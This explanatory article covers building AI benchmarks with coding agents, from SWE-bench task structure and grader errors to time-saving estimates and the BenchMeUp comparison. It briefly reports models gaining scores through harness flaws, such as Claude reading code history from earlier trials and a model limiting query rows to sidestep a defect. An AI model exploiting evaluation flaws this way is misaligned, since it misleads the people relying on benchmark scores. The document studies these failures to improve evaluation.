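# Building AI benchmarks with coding agents: the time saved and the work a reliable benchmark still needs

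## What a benchmark consists of and what it means to vibe-code one

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Many older benchmarks consist of questions with short answers, often multiple choice. Many current ones let a model edit files and run commands on a computer, then check the state it leaves behind. A benchmark of this kind is a sizeable piece of software, and coding agents (language models that write, run and edit code over many steps with little supervision) can now write most of it. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the benchmark developer Tom Adamczewski guessed that AI makes him about twice as fast. But the time saved is of little use if the scores are misleading, which can happen even when the software runs without errors.

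### One task, from instructions to score

A small bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, shows how the parts fit together. Django checks each new username against a pattern, `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should admit only letters, digits and a few symbols. Grosse pointed out to the Django developers, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, that the closing `$` in Python's pattern language also matches just before a line break at the very end of a text. Django therefore accepted usernames that ended with an invisible line break. The developers replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the true end, in both the ASCII and Unicode username validators.

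That repair later became a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether language models can fix real bugs from open-source projects. The task has four pieces. The instructions are the text of the bug report. The environment is everything the model works in, which here is a copy of Django from just before the fix and a matching version of Python, usually inside a container (an isolated set of files and programs that software can create and delete quickly). The reference solution is an answer known to be correct, here the developers' own two-line change. The grader determines whether an answer counts as correct, here with a set of automated tests that the model never sees. Other benchmarks compare the answer with a stored one, score it against a written rubric, or use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to grade it.

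Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, uses much the same division. Harbor's *Overview* describes a task as a folder with an instruction file, a container definition, a solution script and a test script. The test script has to write a number, called the reward, into a results file.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of hidden tests for a SWE-bench task. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. For the Django task, such a test would submit a username ending in a newline and expect a rejection. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and they catch repairs that break something else, such as a validator that now rejects every username.

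The harness is the software that gives tasks to a model, runs it and records the results. For the Django task a typical harness works like this:

1. It starts a clean container with the unrepaired code and gives the model the bug report.
2. The model searches the code, edits it and stops. The harness saves the edits as a patch, a file that lists changes to code.
3. The harness restores the original code, applies the patch and runs both sets of tests.
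4. It compares the results with the list of tests that should pass. Under the rule in *SWE-bench* (2023), the model has solved the task only if every test on the list passes, and a missing test counts as a failure.
5. When all tasks are done, it computes the score, which is the share of tasks solved.

SWE-bench Verified, a subset that OpenAI curated with the help of software engineers, has 500 tasks, so the Django bug is worth 0.2 percentage points. The score also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the scaffold from the evaluation harness and notes that any test of "an agent" tests the model and scaffold together.

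### Vibe coding

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He described building software by talking to a language model, accepting every change without reading it, and pasting error messages back in until the errors went away. The aim was to "forget that the code even exists". He thought the method was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026) defines the practice by how the developer checks the result, which is by running the code instead of reading it.

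People soon stretched the term to cover any programming with AI help. Willison (2025) objected within weeks in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, arguing that if a person has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain to someone else how it works, it is ordinary software development, even if a model typed it. *Vibe coding case study*, by Edward Yang (ezyang), also keeps to the original meaning. Yang used about 150 prompts to build a viewer for database queries, and picked the project partly because bugs could do little harm. The viewer only reads data, so the worst outcome is a query that doesn't work.

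That distinction has since become harder to maintain. By May 2026, Willison (2026) admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* to no longer reviewing every line that agents write, even for production software. Willison also noticed that in half an hour an agent can produce a repository with a hundred commits, a polished readme and comprehensive tests that looks the same as a project that had months of care. For anyone judging a benchmark, good documentation and a full test suite are now much weaker evidence that a person thought about the details.

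Vibe-coding a benchmark means asking an agent to write the tasks, graders and harness, running the benchmark on a few models, having the agent fix whatever breaks, and accepting the result without reading the tasks and graders closely. Someone who uses the same agent but reads each task, tries to break each grader and throws out the bad ones is not vibe coding, even if the agent wrote every line.

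### The working draft

People who vibe-code a benchmark tend to stop once the harness runs from start to finish without crashing and different models get different scores, though the benchmark is still a working draft at that point.

Stopping there is often reasonable for an ordinary application, because the person using it can see most of the bugs that matter. Yang clicked around, found something broken, such as a filter that did nothing, and asked for a fix. A bug in a grader is harder to notice because it turns a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass, and both are normal outputs. Rerunning the benchmark won't expose the bug, and the results table can still look tidy.

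Models can score differently on a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with the skill it is meant to test. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that appeared to have improved at a task involving database queries. The model had picked up a habit of limiting how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once an Anthropic engineer fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

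A benchmark is reliable in the everyday sense if readers can act on its scores. That requires evidence that the grading is correct, that the score reflects the ability in the benchmark's title (construct validity), that the tasks represent the full range of situations the builder makes claims about (coverage), and that repeated runs give about the same score (reliability in the narrow sense). A working draft does not establish any of the four, and the Django task could fail on any of them without producing an error message.

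### How a clean run can go wrong

If the hidden tests check for a trailing newline only on the ASCII validator, a model that fixes that validator but leaves the Unicode one broken will pass. This is a false pass, a wrong answer that the grader accepts. The grader can also reject a correct answer, which is called a false fail. For example, if a test requires the validator's pattern to match the reference solution's character by character, it will fail a model that fixes the bug by keeping the original pattern and adding a separate check for line breaks.

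Both kinds occur in published benchmarks. In one SWE-bench Verified task, on the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the bug report never mentions. OpenAI found that many valid solutions fail this task because they lack a function with that name. A task is underspecified when, as here, its grader requires something the instructions do not state. As for false passes, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used generated tests to compare passing patches with the reference fixes and found that, on average, 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Not every difference is an error, so the share of false passes could well be lower.

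Grading errors can also change a score substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes, though some of the increase came from a less restrictive scaffold.

Even with a perfect grader, passing the Django task wouldn't necessarily show much skill at fixing bugs. Grosse's report explains the cause and suggests a corrected pattern, so a model can produce most of the fix by copying from its instructions. It can also pass from memory. When OpenAI prompted Google's Gemini 3 Flash with only the task's identifier, the model reproduced details of the bug report and the exact fix. This is called contamination, which means the benchmark's tasks or answers were in the model's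 training data. In either case the grade would be correct, because the code works, but it wouldn't show that the model can track down and repair an unfamiliar bug.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions. Task validity means that a model should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the grader should report success if and only if the model has completed the task. Letting a model copy the suggested fix violates task validity, and a test that ignores the Unicode validator violates outcome validity.

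The benchmark τ-bench simulates customer service. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. The software worked throughout, but an agent that returned only empty responses got credit for these tasks. It scored 38% without any understanding of the airline's rules, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o.

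Gaps in coverage are harder to see from the results, because a run only measures performance on the tasks in it. A builder could assemble fifty tasks modelled on the Django one, each a short Python repair with the cause spelled out and flawless tests, and call the set a benchmark of bug-fixing ability. The scores would not reveal that the set had no fault spread across ten files and no bug whose reporter didn't know the cause. Real benchmarks have similar limits. The original SWE-bench drew on 12 repositories, all of them Python.

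In measurement theory, coverage is part of construct validity. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) calls it content validity, and reports that published benchmarks often attach broad labels to a single pass rate. Coverage is still worth treating separately when building a benchmark, because the remedy is different. A builder can discover that the existing tasks reward copying by reading them closely, but finding out what is missing requires a list of what the benchmark should cover, drawn up independently of the tasks.

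Finally, a benchmark needs repeated runs, because language models vary from one attempt to the next. Anthropic calls each attempt a trial for this reason. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of fifty independent tasks. Its expected score is 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The difference between the scores of two runs then has a standard deviation of about 10 points. Someone who entered the same model twice under two names could therefore quite easily see "different models get different scores".

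The environment can also distort scores. If the harness reuses the Django container without resetting it, the first model's fix is still there and the second model passes by doing nothing. Anthropic saw a milder version of this internally, when Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by reading the code history from earlier trials. A score can also be stable but wrong, because tests that don't cover the Unicode validator will miss mistakes in it on every run.

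### What depends on the scores

Developers publish benchmark scores when they release models, as evidence that the new model is better than the last. Berndt and colleagues collected nine coding benchmarks from the release reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Two of them, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, appear in all three reports, so a fault in either would distort the comparison for customers of all three companies.

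Buyers of AI models also run their own benchmarks. Anthropic, which sells models, says that teams with good tests can adopt a new model in days, while others spend weeks checking it. Tests with poor coverage can mislead buyers about a model. The code-review startup Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests posed coding problems to solve in one go and missed the model's gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo had to build new tests to detect those gains.

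Regulators and safety teams also use benchmark results. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) report in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act. OpenAI uses evaluation results in deployment decisions, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to release.

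METR, an independent evaluator, found that the instructions for several tasks in its benchmark of how long a task AI can complete were to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions lost credit. A false fail like this is unfair to the model's developer in a sales comparison, and in a test for dangerous abilities it could make a model look safer than it is.

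## How much time coding agents save, and on which parts of the work

Building a benchmark involves at least eight jobs, and coding agents speed up some of them far more than others. Researchers don't seem to have timed each job with and without an agent, so the last column of this table is a rough judgement based on builders' accounts and studies of ordinary software development.

| Job | What it involves | How much agents help |
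|---|---|---|
| Idea | Choosing an ability to test and problems that would test it | A little. Agents can brainstorm, but few of the ideas may be usable |
| Specification | Deciding what counts as success and what to leave out | Somewhat. Agents draft quickly, and a person still has to choose |
| Tasks | Finding or writing the problems | A lot if the builder can adapt existing code, much less if the problems need rare expertise |
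| Environments | Setting up containers, databases and other services | A lot |
| Graders | Writing tests, rubrics or prompts for an LLM judge | A lot with the code, less with deciding what a right answer is |
| Harness | Running the models and recording results | A lot |
| Pilot runs | Trying the benchmark on a few models | Somewhat. Agents can start and debug runs, but the tested models still need their hours or days |
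| Review | Reading tasks and graders and looking for errors | Unclear. It depends on how much checking a person is willing to hand over |

The gap between writing code and reviewing it also appears in surveys of developers. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) asked developers twice how AI had changed the time they spent on six development tasks. In the second survey, 82% reported spending less time writing code. Reviewing was the only task on which developers did not, on average, report saving time.

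Agents are useful for more than coding. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey of technical staff at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Staff assessed the agents they had used that week, and in 89% of these assessments they reported some use besides coding, such as analysis, research or planning. Agents may well shorten the idea and specification stages too, though how often people use an agent is weak evidence of how much time it saves them.

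### Two estimates from Epoch AI

Tom Adamczewski made his guess of a twofold speed-up while discussing his work on MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR and presented in June 2026 in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. Each task gives a model the documentation of an existing program and a copy that it can run but whose source code it cannot read. The model has to rewrite the program so that its output matches the original's exactly. The 25 target programs range from Unix utilities to interpreters for programming languages.

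This is close to the best case for a coding agent, because nearly all the construction work is software and the original program supplies the right answers, leaving the builder few judgements about what counts as correct. Adamczewski told Epoch AI that people are bad at estimating the speedup from coding agents, and that he would say twofold only with a "gun to my head". He also thought that three engineers would have made the project much faster, since he was the main person on it with a lot of engineering experience.

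Coding agents did not shorten some of the waiting involved in building a benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a single run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. Writing code faster won't help much if a builder wants to see the result of such a run before changing the task.

Each contributor to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, writes a program that checks proposed solutions to their problem. Some used AI for this, and Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, called the speed-up moderate. Finding a suitable problem is harder. It has to be unsolved and reasonably interesting, with solutions that a program can verify, and Burnham did not think AI systems were very good at finding such problems. Many mathematicians can look for them at the same time, but Burnham reviews every problem personally, which also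 limits the pace.

Burnham spoke before MirrorCode's release, so newer models may be better at suggesting problems. But if a model suggested twice as many problems, Burnham would have twice as many to review.

### Quick builds and slow ones

Builders have published a few anecdotal accounts of how they made their benchmarks. Some of these accounts also promote a product, and none of the builders also built the same benchmark without agents for comparison.

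*Building a Custom Benchmark for Sonnet 5* (Vo, 2026) describes the How I AI Bench, which compares models on product documents, app prototypes, coding tasks and conversational tone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built almost all of the first version. It produced a working system in about 45 minutes. The system sent fixed prompts to five models, had two LLM judges score the outputs, and displayed the outputs without model names for a person to rate. Vo was recording a podcast episode while the agent worked, so this took little of her own time. The agent also didn't have to start from scratch, because Vo reused repositories, datasets and a prototype harness from earlier projects.

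Vo then rated roughly 64 outputs by hand, and her ranking was almost the reverse of the LLM judges' ranking. Gemini 3 Pro, which the judges had placed in a tie for first, came last in hers. The judges caught broken features that she had missed, while her scores depended more on clarity, design and voice. Her final index gives her own ratings 70% of the weight, so a new model needs more human rating before it can get a full score. The agent had done most of the work of building the benchmark, but Vo still had to decide what a good answer looks like.

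FlareBench tests how well coding agents build software on Cloudflare, a platform for hosting websites and applications. *FlareBench how it was made*, from the company Jezweb, reports 117 commits (saved sets of changes to the code) in five days, starting on 31 May 2026. By the end of the first day, the benchmark had a harness, a grading scheme, a website and five tasks written by hand. The second day had 55 more commits and a run of sixteen models.

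Many of the 117 commits have little to do with the benchmark, because by the third day Jezweb had turned most of its effort to a related product, a library of coding advice extracted from documentation. Jezweb also doesn't report the hours worked or the share of the code that agents wrote. It had to rebuild its first graders, which looked for fixed forms of output. One model received a false verdict because a grader checked for a particular filename. The rebuilt graders check what happened on the live site.

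GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023, took much more human effort. Burnham recalls that many experts reviewed each question and tried questions from outside their own fields, to confirm, for example, that physicists found the chemistry questions hard. This made the benchmark slow and expensive to build. Burnham thinks the effort was worthwhile because models took about two years to reach the top of the scale, much longer than some mathematics benchmarks lasted despite being designed to be hard.

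Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, also used a slower method to build Vibe Code Bench. The name refers to the models' task, which is to build a whole web application from one written request, not to how Vals AI made the benchmark. Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, counts 100 application descriptions, about 1,000 workflows to test and about 10,000 individual checks.

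Much of the effort went into grading. Conventional tests depend on the names and structure of the code, and specifying those in advance would have made the requests unrealistic. Vals AI tried two kinds of generated tests and an agent that clicks through the finished application in a browser, and kept only the agent. It then had to tune the agent until its verdicts agreed with human testers' verdicts. The agent sometimes kept trying longer than the humans and found working features that they had marked as missing. Grading one application this way cost $10 to $20, often more than having the model build it.

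Researchers at Vals AI also spent a significant part of their time on infrastructure, because running many containers at once was harder than they had expected. They did this work in 2025, and today's agents could probably take over more of it. Agents would help less with the comparison against human testers, since people still have to do the testing.

The difference between five days and a much longer project doesn't show how much time agents saved, because a smaller benchmark with a narrower purpose would be quicker to build with or without AI. FlareBench began with five tasks, and Vo wanted it to reflect her own taste, whereas Vals AI wanted to rank models for the public.

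### Why builders misjudge their own speed-up

Adamczewski had good reason to distrust his own estimate. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial at METR with 16 developers and 246 real tasks, randomly deciding for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

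The slowdown is weak evidence about building a benchmark today, because the developers were using early-2025 tools on large, mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average, whereas a benchmark is often new code. The gap between what people believed and what the researchers measured is more relevant, because anyone who reports a speed-up from memory could make the same mistake.

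METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and 57 developers. In February 2026, it reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers from the first trial and 4% less among new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the figures unreliable and the true savings probably larger, because many developers refused to give up AI for half of their work, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. Some developers also couldn't easily say how long a task had taken them, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Anyone who builds a benchmark with several agents at once will have the same difficulty.

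In its newest follow-up, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but on three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who know the earlier results, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents gave a figure of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

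Real gains have probably grown since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, covers a November METR report which estimates that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did up to October 2025, probably in large part because of AI. That estimate doesn't apply to one person building a benchmark, because it describes a whole company with unreleased models and a lot of computing power. A builder can get a more trustworthy figure by logging the hours spent on each job as the work happens.

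### Adding up the savings

Suppose that a benchmark takes time T to build without AI, and that an agent makes a share p of the work s times faster. The rest of the work still takes (1−p)T, and the accelerated part takes pT/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1−p) + p/s)

This is called Amdahl's law. If agents make half of the work ten times faster, then p = 0.5 and s = 10, and the speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if the agents finished their half instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so the speed-up could never exceed 2. In general, the limit is 1/(1−p).

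Adamczewski's guess of a twofold speed-up would fit an agent that makes all of the work twice as fast, or one that makes 56% of the work ten times faster and doesn't help with the rest. Better agents could raise the speed-up much further in the first case, but only to about 2.3 in the second if they still didn't help with the other 44%.

The formula assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but people tend to do more of a task when it takes less time. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) imagines an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code. If AI doubles the coding speed, the same output takes six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.33, as the formula predicts. If the engineer still works eight hours and writes twice as much code, that day's output would have taken twelve hours without AI, which looks like a speed-up of 1.5. Under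 METR's assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures.

Researchers disagree about how far extra code can make up for the slower jobs. Kwa (2026), also of METR, derives the same ceiling of 1/(1−p) when other work is a strict bottleneck, but argues that this case does not fit Anthropic. Contributors there were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If half of their work had been coding and the other half a strict bottleneck, their code output could only have doubled. A standard economic model that lets one input partly replace another gives an overall gain of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree with these assumptions.

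The strict version seems more accurate for a benchmark. Extra tasks reduce the random variation in a score, but they can't make up for missing review if the same faulty grader scores all of them.

### When review stays slow

In a hypothetical build that takes 100 hours without AI, the builder might spend 50 hours on construction (tasks, environments, graders and harness), 30 on review, and 20 on the idea and specification. This example illustrates how much the total time saved depends on review.

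| What changes | Construction | Review | Idea and specification | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Construction 10 times faster | 5 | 30 | 20 | 55 | 1.82 |
| Construction 100 times faster | 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 50.5 | 1.98 |
| Construction 10 times faster, review twice as fast | 5 | 15 | 20 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Both 10 times faster | 5 | 3 | 20 | 28 | 3.57 |
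| Construction 10 times faster, no review | 5 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 4 |

Once construction is ten times faster, it takes 5 hours and review takes 30, which is more than half of the remaining time. Making the agent another ten times faster then saves only 4.5 hours, while doubling the speed of review saves 15. If the builder uses the faster agent to make five times as many tasks, and both jobs grow in proportion, construction rises to 25 hours and review to 150.

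Companies that write ordinary software have run into this bottleneck. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that adopting coding agents led them to write 30% more code. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision.

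AI can speed up review as well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. After ten months, they had nearly doubled the number of code changes merged per engineer, which was the company's measure of output. Each reviewer's load also doubled, automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that the company had to undo or repair did not rise.

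That result is encouraging for AI review, but it only partly applies to benchmarks. Grading errors are harder to notice than faults in ordinary software, so a builder could stop reviewing, miss the errors, and make no more repairs than before. The total hours wouldn't reveal this either, because skipping review altogether gives the largest speed-up in the table.

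## What an agent delivers when asked for a whole benchmark

The hours saved don't show whether the finished tasks work. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) gave the same written specifications to a general-purpose coding agent and to their own pipeline, also called BenchMeUp. The pipeline divides the job among several agents and tests each step. Of the 200 tasks the general-purpose agent delivered, 10 met all seven of the researchers' criteria, compared with 180 of the pipeline's 198.

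### The same order to two builders

The specifications covered four kinds of task. Program repair means fixing a bug in a Java program, and issue reproduction means writing a test that fails because of a reported problem. Compiler autotuning means finding compiler settings that make a C program run faster. The fourth kind is removing a warning raised by SonarQube, a tool that scans code for likely faults. Each specification was between 805 and 2,381 words long and set out what a task had to contain, where it could come from and what counted as a correct answer. Bouzenia and Pradel asked for fifty tasks of each kind.

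The general-purpose agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-cost model. Bouzenia and Pradel ran many sessions in parallel and asked each for only five tasks, because Codex stopped early or ran out of context when they asked for more. Each session was limited to eight hours and $2.50, but none reached either limit. Tasks cost $0.07 on average, or about $0.35 per session. This is close to vibe-coding a benchmark, since nobody read the tasks or sent any back.

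BenchMeUp works in four phases. In the first, Claude Opus 5 turns the specification into search rules and a construction plan. The rules are needed because a specification leaves a lot open to interpretation. For example, the one for program repair asked for bugs from "popular" and "actively maintained" projects, which the rules defined as having at least 100 GitHub stars and some activity in the last 12 months. The rules also required a commit that appears to fix a real bug and changes both the program and its tests. The construction plan lists the stages of building a task, the files each stage must produce and the checks they must pass. A second language model compares both documents with the specification and sends them back for revision. If it still rejects them after a set number of rounds, the researcher has to step in.

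These choices affect what the benchmark contains. The median project in the finished program-repair benchmark had 141 stars, compared with 1,391 in Defects4J, an established benchmark of Java bugs. A researcher who wanted well-known projects would have had to notice the 100-star threshold and raise it.

In the second phase, four agents running Opus 5 search for bugs. They start 20 minutes apart, and each receives a summary of where the others have already looked. For each candidate, an agent has to supply a script that looks up the commit at its source, so it can't simply name a bug from memory. The pipeline runs this script before it accepts the candidate. The search found 639 candidates, including a commit to a project called SOS with the message "Fix bug with observation identifier becoming too long".

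In the third phase, agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same model that Codex used, turn candidates into tasks. For the SOS bug, the agent split the developers' commit into one patch with the new test and another with the repair. Adding only the test to the old code gives the broken program that a model must fix. The agent also wrote the container definition and the build and test scripts. Across all four benchmarks, the construction agents tried 332 candidates and dropped 134 that turned out not to fit the specification or that the agents couldn't get to work.

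In the fourth phase, packaging, the pipeline gives every task the same set of commands, so a harness can build or test any task without knowing how its scripts are organised. The pipeline then tries these commands in a new container, and all but two of the 198 tasks passed.

### Replay in a fresh environment

During construction, the pipeline checks each stage itself instead of relying on an agent's report that the stage is finished. It copies the agent's files into a new container, runs the scripts there and compares the results with those in the plan. For the SOS task, the new test had to fail before the repair and pass after it, and the scripts had to accept the developers' repair and reject an empty patch. If a check fails, the agent receives the error and tries again. The pipeline also repeats the checks from earlier stages, in case a later change has broken something.

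Fresh-environment replay means running a task again in a clean container to check that it does not depend on anything left over from its construction. After an hour's work on a project, an agent may have installed packages by hand, changed a directory or set a variable that exists only in its current session. The task may then work only in that agent's container.

Of the 198 tasks that BenchMeUp finished, 108 had failed at least one replay. Of the 170 failures in total, 82 came from builds that relied on something left in the agent's container and 47 from test scripts that didn't work in the new container.

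Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HerAgent*, saw the same effect with an agent that prepares open-source projects to run. In one experiment on 54 projects, the agent repaired problems in its live container but did not copy the repairs back into the setup script. In that container, 66.7% of the projects passed the agent's own checks, but only 37.0% still passed when the script ran in a clean container. In the full system, which writes each repair back to the script, both figures were 96.3%.

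### From 200 tasks to ten

Codex delivered fifty tasks of each kind, as requested. Bouzenia and Pradel then applied seven criteria in sequence and removed any task that failed one.

| Criterion | What the task needs | Codex tasks left | BenchMeUp tasks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | | 200 | 198 |
| Real | A source that exists | 194 | 197 |
| Admissible | A source that meets the specification's conditions | 161 | 188 |
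| Unique | No duplicate among the other tasks | 121 | 188 |
| Complete | All the required files | 91 | 188 |
| Builds | An environment that builds from those files | 30 | 188 |
| Functional | Commands that run | 14 | 186 |
| Expected | Commands that give the right results | 10 | 180 |

The first criterion catches invented sources, such as a commit that doesn't exist, and Codex did fairly well on it. The second catches real material of the wrong kind. One session accepted style changes and new features as "bugs", while another accepted only repairs to faulty behaviour. Codex lost 21 of its 50 program-repair tasks on the second criterion.

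Another 40 tasks were removed as duplicates, 32 of them in compiler autotuning. Codex picked its sources from memory instead of searching for them, and its sessions worked in separate workspaces, so several sessions probably chose the same well-known C programs. This would be one of the easier faults to prevent, for example by giving each session a list of the programs already in use.

Another 30 tasks dropped out because they had missing files. The largest loss then came from environments that didn't build, which affected 61 of the 91 tasks that had all their files. Replay reveals this fault immediately. A typical cause is that the task relies on software already installed on the machine where the agent made it.

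The last two criteria concern the commands that a harness uses to prepare and grade a task. A command may crash, or it may run and give the wrong result, such as failing a correctly repaired program. Codex's commands were also inconsistent, although it had been told to use a common interface. The script `run_tests.sh` ran every test in one task and only the test for the bug in another. Ten tasks met all the criteria: three program repairs, three issues and four compiler tasks. None of the fifty SonarQube tasks did.

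The criteria were applied in sequence, so the table doesn't show how many more usable tasks fixing a single fault would have produced. Replacing the 40 duplicates with new programs would not have produced 40 more, because most of the tasks that passed the duplicate check failed a later one.

### The cost of a usable task

At $0.07 per task against $0.79, Codex looks like the much cheaper builder. A fairer figure is the cost per usable task, which is the price of a delivered task divided by the share that meet the criteria:

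- Codex: $0.07 / (10/200) = $1.40
- BenchMeUp: $0.79 / (180/198) = about $0.87

Both figures include only the fees for running the models, not the work of finding out which tasks are usable. A person checking tasks in random order would need to check 20 of Codex's, on average, to find a usable one, compared with 1.1 of BenchMeUp's. If each check took ten minutes, that would be 200 minutes per usable task for Codex and 11 for BenchMeUp. If the reviewer earned $60 an hour, the total cost per usable task would be about $201 for Codex and $12 for BenchMeUp.

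Software can do much of this checking. Bouzenia and Pradel applied all seven criteria with scripts, and a script that only tries to build each container would discard many of Codex's bad tasks for very little money. But the researchers had to write these scripts, test them by hand and adapt them to each kind of task. A builder who has done that work might as well send the failures back to the agent, which is largely what BenchMeUp does.

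Prices also vary widely around the $1.40 average. Codex produced no usable SonarQube tasks, so a price per usable task can't be calculated there. Ordering more compiler tasks would probably raise the price of each, because every new batch would contain more duplicates of programs already chosen.

The same calculation isn't possible for time. BenchMeUp took an average of 36 minutes per task. This seems to be elapsed time with four construction agents working in parallel, because 48 SonarQube tasks at 60 minutes each exactly fill the 48-hour construction limit. Codex's average of 14 minutes matches 48 hours divided by 200 tasks, but Bouzenia and Pradel don't state whether those 48 hours are elapsed time or the total across parallel sessions.

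Prices under a dollar are unusually low even for a pipeline. They depend on a cheap model doing most of the work and on a supply of existing code to adapt. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) reports a cost of $35 to $40 and one to two hours for each accepted task in a benchmark for personal assistants. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 built and tested the tasks, and people reviewed them. Writing tasks by hand takes far longer. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) cites more than 40 hours of maintainers' time per task for FrontierCode, a handwritten benchmark. The paper's own pipeline turned 242 of 338 episodes from recorded coding sessions into finished tasks. Writing and calibrating the tests used 58.2% of the tokens, the units in which providers measure model use, while rebuilding the environments used only 2.5%.

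### How much of the gap is due to the pipeline

BenchMeUp used a stronger model, Opus 5, for planning and searching, while Codex used DeepSeek V4 Flash for everything. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Claude Opus 5* scores Opus 5 at 63 and the July release of V4 Flash at 52 on its general index of model ability. Bouzenia and Pradel don't specify which release of V4 Flash they used. *GameASG-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build games, ran both models in the same harness, Claude Code. Opus 5 completed 24 of 47 tasks and V4 Flash completed 18.

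A better model would therefore have helped Codex, especially in choosing sources, but the difference in models probably doesn't explain most of the gap. After the first three criteria, the remaining ones depended on construction, for which both sides used V4 Flash. Of the tasks that passed the first three, 10 of Codex's 121 also passed the rest (8%), compared with 180 of BenchMeUp's 188 (96%). The two sides weren't fully comparable, because Opus 5 had written BenchMeUp's construction plan and the pipeline had already dropped the candidates that its agents couldn't get to work.

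Bouzenia and Pradel did not test Codex running Opus 5 throughout, but they did try Opus 5 as the construction model inside BenchMeUp, on every kind of task except SonarQube warnings. With Opus 5, BenchMeUp again delivered 50 tasks of each kind and took about 9 minutes per task instead of 25. Opus 5 also succeeded with 40 candidates that V4 Flash had dropped, but it cost about $10 per task, compared with about 24 cents for construction with V4 Flash.

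*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) separates the two influences better, though only for setting up environments. The researchers ran Codex, Claude Code and their own structured pipeline on the same models and asked for container definitions for 54 software projects. The pipeline produced 43.5 working environments on average, compared with 23.5 for the general-purpose agents. The researchers used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, because the strongest models can make up for a poor setup, so the difference may well be smaller today.

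Some of that difference also seems to come from how much work each system did. The general-purpose agents got one request to write a container definition and took less than a minute and a half on average, which leaves little time to build it and repair the errors. The pipeline's averages ranged from about 12 to 43 minutes. The pipeline also cost more per working environment, at about $11.60 with Claude Opus 4, compared with $1.25 for Claude Code. So a structured pipeline isn't always cheaper per usable result. It was cheaper in Bouzenia and Pradel's experiment because so few of Codex's tasks worked.

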